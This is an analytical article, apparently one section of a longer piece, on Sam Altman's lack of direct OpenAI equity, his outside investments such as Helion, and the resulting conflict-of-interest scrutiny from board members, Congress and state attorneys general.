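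The fund could still have made Altman's answer misleading if he had been entitled to carried interest, a share of the fund's profits. His reply to Kennedy suggested that running OpenAI brought him little beyond a small salary, and profits from a fund that benefited from OpenAI's name would have been a large exception. He would also have had a personal reason to steer OpenAI's help towards startups in the fund. If OpenAI's statement is accurate, he had no such entitlement, so the fund gave him nothing financial to disclose to Kennedy. The Y Combinator interest is therefore much stronger evidence that his answer was misleading.

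Altman's silence about the fund mattered more for the board than for the Senate. Kennedy asked about Altman's income in passing, but the directors were responsible for overseeing him and needed to know that he controlled $175 million of other people's money under OpenAI's name, whether or not he stood to profit.

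## Was he later offered shares, and does it matter that he has none?

In 2024, OpenAI's board discussed giving Altman shares, but nobody has reported that it made him an offer, and in October 2026 he still owned none directly. In May 2026, Molo attacked him for not telling the Senate about an interest in OpenAI. That same week, ten state attorneys general objected that his interest in OpenAI was too small, because his money was in other companies, some of which did business with OpenAI.

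### The reports of a 7% stake

In late September 2024, Reuters' *OpenAI to remove non-profit control and give Sam Altman equity, sources say* (2024) described a plan to turn OpenAI's main business into a for-profit benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. Altman would receive equity for the first time, though Reuters' unnamed sources didn't say how much. Soon after, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discusses Giving Altman 7% Stake in For-Profit Shift* (2024), also citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI was discussing a 7% stake.

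OpenAI was then seeking money at a valuation of about $150 billion, which made 7% worth $10.5 billion. Despite the startling sum, 7% was an ordinary stake for a founder. Goldman, Hays and Kopytoff (2024), in *Why investors want startup founders to own equity*, quoted a pay consultant who put the median stake at around 6.5% for male founders who had raised more than $90 million. One venture capitalist told them it was odd that Altman had no equity in the first place.

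Altman denied the reports at a staff meeting on 26 September, calling talk of a "giant equity stake" "just not true" and saying there were "no current plans", according to an attendee who spoke to CNBC. NBC Boston carried CNBC's report as *Sam Altman tells OpenAI staff there's no plan for him to receive*. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, told CNBC that the directors had discussed whether paying Altman in equity would help the company and its mission, but had not discussed specific figures or decided anything.

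Altman's denial and Taylor's statement are compatible, since a board can discuss an idea without having a plan. Taylor's statement is harder to reconcile with the 7% figure, unless the figure came from outside the board, such as from investors or their advisers. The idea does seem to have come from investors. Altman and OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that investors were worried about his lack of equity. A source told Goldman and colleagues that investors were "pushing hard" and that Altman was resisting, on the grounds that anyone who didn't understand his motivation shouldn't be investing. That source may only have been repeating what Altman told his staff. A former employee guessed instead that he was waiting for the board and shareholders to bring him an offer once the new structure had settled.

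### What the recapitalisation gave him

OpenAI finished its restructuring on 28 October 2025 and said the same day that Altman would not get a stake (Sophia, 2025, *OpenAI says CEO Altman will not get a stake*). OpenAI had also dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, and the nonprofit received equity that Taylor valued at about $130 billion. Altman gained only through the Y Combinator fund, whose returns from OpenAI no longer had a cap.

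If the nonprofit's 26% was worth $130 billion, the whole company was worth $500 billion, and a hypothetical 7% stake for Altman would have been worth $35 billion. At the $852 billion valuation of spring 2026, it would have been worth almost $60 billion. Both figures ignore dilution, which shrinks existing shareholders' percentages when a company issues new shares. If dilution had reduced Altman's 7% by a fifth, to 5.6%, his stake would still have been worth about $48 billion at the later valuation.

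His co-founders' stakes suggest that such sums are plausible. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified on 4 May 2026 that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, a figure that Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026) describes as previously unknown. That is about 3.5% of the company, and Brockman said he had invested none of his own money, according to AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B*. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI two years earlier, estimated his own stake at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Employees were receiving an average of $1.5 million in stock, according to Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*.

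Altman therefore gave up probably tens of billions of dollars by not taking shares, assuming he would have been treated like Brockman. He was going without the reward that chief executives normally get, which supports the part of his Senate answer that people tend to forget in the argument over the Y Combinator fund.

### "This big trust-destroying thing"

Altman now thinks going without equity was a mistake. In a Vanity Fair interview recorded on 11 September 2026 and published on 5 October, he confirmed that he had no direct equity, only "this tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old Y Combinator investment. He said that most people don't think about the world the way he had, and that his lack of equity had "weirdly" become a "big trust-destroying thing". The quotations come from Dina (2026), *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*.

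"Tiny" fairly describes his share of the company, though not necessarily the share's dollar value. Altman also mentioned this stake when he said he had no direct equity, a qualification he left out when Kennedy asked "Really?"

His regret is easy to understand, because when a rich man says he doesn't want billions of dollars, people look for what he does want, and each indirect interest that becomes public looks like the answer. The interviewer, Mark Guiducci, asked whether Altman did the job for power. Altman said that "would be closer to true", then added that he wanted to have the most interesting and impactful job in the world and to leave a mark. This explains his motives more fully than his answer to Kennedy did, though it doesn't contradict his claim that he loved the work.

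Altman's regret was also convenient, because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors had been asking for years why its chief executive owned none. He did not say in the quoted remarks that he was seeking shares now, and no newer proposal to give him any seems to have surfaced. (Vanity Fair disclosed that its parent company, Condé Nast, has a content deal with OpenAI.)

### Would shares improve his incentives?

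Investors like a chief executive to own shares because he then gains or loses along with them. Without shares, he has less reason to care whether a deal is good for the company. The attorneys general applied this reasoning to Altman in their letter, which PYMNTS's *Sam Altman’s Investments Face Scrutiny From Oversight Committee* quotes in part. They wrote that because he has no direct equity, "his personal financial interests have only limited alignment with OpenAI's financial performance".

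His other investments make this a practical concern. On 12 May 2026 Molo showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, valued at the end of 2025. According to The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026), a Reuters report, they included $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion Energy, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in the anti-ageing drug developer Retro Biosciences. Those three total almost $2.6 billion, well over half of the $4 billion Forbes estimates Altman is worth. He had already sold a stake in Reddit. Musk's lawyers also brought up Cerebras, a chip startup in which Altman has a stake, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). OpenAI has said it will spend heavily on Cerebras chips.

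Altman has also borrowed from JPMorgan against some of his startup shares and invested the money, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. Such a loan gives the borrower an extra reason to want his startups' valuations not to fall, because the lender can usually ask for more collateral or early repayment if they do.

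None of this shows that any deal was bad for OpenAI. The company needs computer chips and a way to take payments, and an investor as active as Altman would have trouble avoiding every company that might supply them. Helion is a better test, because Altman proposed a deal that could have made him billions of dollars.

### The Helion proposal

Helion is trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. Altman has been a shareholder since 2014 and invested $375 million in 2021, a figure given in a House Oversight Committee letter (2026). He chaired the company's board until March 2026. He acknowledged at the trial that, while chairing Helion's board, he had spent "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power, GeekWire reported.

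According to Business Today, Helion was running low on cash and had fallen behind on its promises to demonstrate a breakthrough. It hoped to raise $1 billion, and Altman proposed that OpenAI put in about half. The terms valued Helion at about $35 billion, over six times the earlier figure.

If the $1.7 billion in the court document reflected Helion's previous valuation, a sixfold rise would have taken Altman's stake in Helion to roughly $10.2 billion, a gain of $8.5 billion before a little dilution. The gain would have been on paper, since he could hardly have sold that much of a struggling private company at that price. But a higher valuation would have helped him borrow and helped Helion raise more money.

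If Altman had owned 7% of OpenAI, and OpenAI had invested $500 million in Helion and lost all of it, his share of the loss would have been $35 million. That is trivial next to a gain of $8.5 billion, so he would still have had a strong financial reason to propose the deal. A normal founder's stake in OpenAI would not have removed the conflict of interest, which came from his large stake in Helion.

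A large OpenAI stake could still have restrained him indirectly. If he had $60 billion in OpenAI shares, a scandal that took 15% off the company's value would cost him $9 billion, more than he could have made on Helion. He would also have had more reason to spend his time on OpenAI. These are real advantages, but they depend on the scandal coming out and investors caring about it.

Brockman's case suggests that owning shares in OpenAI isn't enough to prevent conflicts of interest. Despite his stake of nearly $30 billion, he too held shares in Helion, and he owned shares in Cerebras at various times when OpenAI was discussing whether to buy it. Public companies usually also restrict what their top executives can invest in.

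Owning shares would also give Altman a conflict of interest. OpenAI says that its mission comes before profit, and Altman told Vanity Fair that the mission would win if the two ever conflicted. A chief executive with $60 billion in stock would lose a lot of money whenever he kept that promise at the expense of the share price. Tracy Barba, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, raised a similar worry with Goldman and colleagues in 2024, warning that company leaders may put financial returns ahead of the long-term effects of AI. The attorneys general were concerned with people who would own OpenAI's stock. Those people would plainly benefit if Altman's interests were more closely aligned with the company's financial performance, but it is less clear that everyone else would.

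### Disclosure and recusal

OpenAI responds that Altman tells the board about his interests and recuses himself from decisions that affect them. After his return in November 2023, a new board tightened its conflict-of-interest policies and set up an audit committee to review possible conflicts. Taylor testified on 11 May 2026 that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his ties to other companies, according to PYMNTS. Taylor also stressed that Altman had recused himself from the Helion discussions, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*.

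Taylor joined the board only after Altman's firing, so his testimony doesn't refute the former directors' claim that they had known too little about Altman's investments. Both accounts could be right if Altman became more open once the rules changed. Taylor was well placed to know what Altman has disclosed since then, but he was defending safeguards his own board had designed. Outsiders can't check those safeguards because OpenAI has not published the details.

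The Helion case gives some idea of how well these safeguards work. OpenAI declined to invest, as a board should be able to do when its chief executive proposes a doubtful deal that would enrich him. Altman took no part in the formal decision, but he had proposed the deal himself, so employees still had to assess an idea they knew came from their boss. Some doubted that Helion's technology would work, and some avoided an internal channel about the deal because they feared their messages would end up in court.

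A separate agreement gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power from Helion by 2035, roughly the output of 25 Hoover Dams. That right costs much less than a $500 million investment and could be useful if fusion works. It already helps Helion, which has cited the contract to potential investors. Business Today reported in April that Helion had cut its fundraising target to $250 million at a valuation of $15 billion, with Thrive Capital, a major OpenAI investor, expected to lead the round. Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a sensational Chinese article based partly on Wall Street Journal reporting, puts the valuation at $15.5 billion in June and Altman's stake at $4.1 billion or more. If that's right, the value of his stake more than doubled in six months, though OpenAI bought no shares.

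Another weakness is that Brockman, the company's second most prominent executive, profits from some of Altman's investments. In 2017 Altman gave him a share, then worth $10 million, of Altman's family office, which manages his private wealth. The head of Musk's family office warned in an email that this could give Brockman "a greater allegiance to Sam". When Musk's lawyer pressed him in court about his loyalty to Altman, Brockman said he didn't know if he would put it that way. The gift is small compared with Brockman's OpenAI stake, but it makes him a less independent check on Altman's deals.

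### The letters from Congress and the states

James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman on 8 May 2026. The committee was investigating whether people use money from nonprofits to inflate the value of companies in which executives or directors have a stake. Comer cited press reports about the Helion proposal, the former directors' concerns and Brockman's share of the family office. He did not mention that OpenAI had turned down the Helion investment. That refusal weakens Helion as an example of charitable money being misused.

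Comer's letter requested, by 22 May, a briefing from an OpenAI legal officer or another official who oversees the audit committee, and documents about that committee and OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies going back to 2015. It did not demand Altman's testimony, although The Decoder reported that Comer had demanded it. Wieder's *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* describes the request correctly.

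Four days later, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, led a group of state attorneys general in writing to Paul Atkins, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI* lists ten states, though some reports counted six. They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest". They were also worried about state pension funds, which would probably become "forced buyers" of OpenAI once its shares entered the pooled funds they invest in, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026).

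They asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings closely and make sure that investors could see four things, which Columbia Gorge News sets out:

- all of Altman's direct and indirect investments in companies that do business with OpenAI or may do so in future
- every deal he had proposed that would benefit a company he had invested in, and how the board had approved or rejected it
- the circumstances of his firing in 2023, including what the board found about his candour, and what OpenAI had done since
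- how OpenAI would manage his conflicts of interest after going public

Neither letter seems to rely on the Senate answer. Comer's doesn't mention it, and neither do the published accounts of the attorneys general's letter. The attorneys general accept the literal claim, since their argument about alignment starts from the premise that Altman has no direct equity.

Neither the committee nor the SEC appears to have announced any findings about Altman as of early December 2026. A separate multistate investigation, which became public in June, concerns possible harm to users, according to PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*.

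OpenAI filed confidentially for a public offering on 8 June (Grinstein, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*), but Altman later ruled out a listing in 2026. A confidential filing lets SEC staff review a draft before investors see it, and the company must publish the document at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. American rules already require that document to describe recent deals worth more than $120,000 in which an executive has a material interest, so it would probably cover the power agreement with Helion if OpenAI lists soon enough. The rejected $500 million investment is less likely to appear, unless the SEC grants the attorneys general's request for fuller disclosure.
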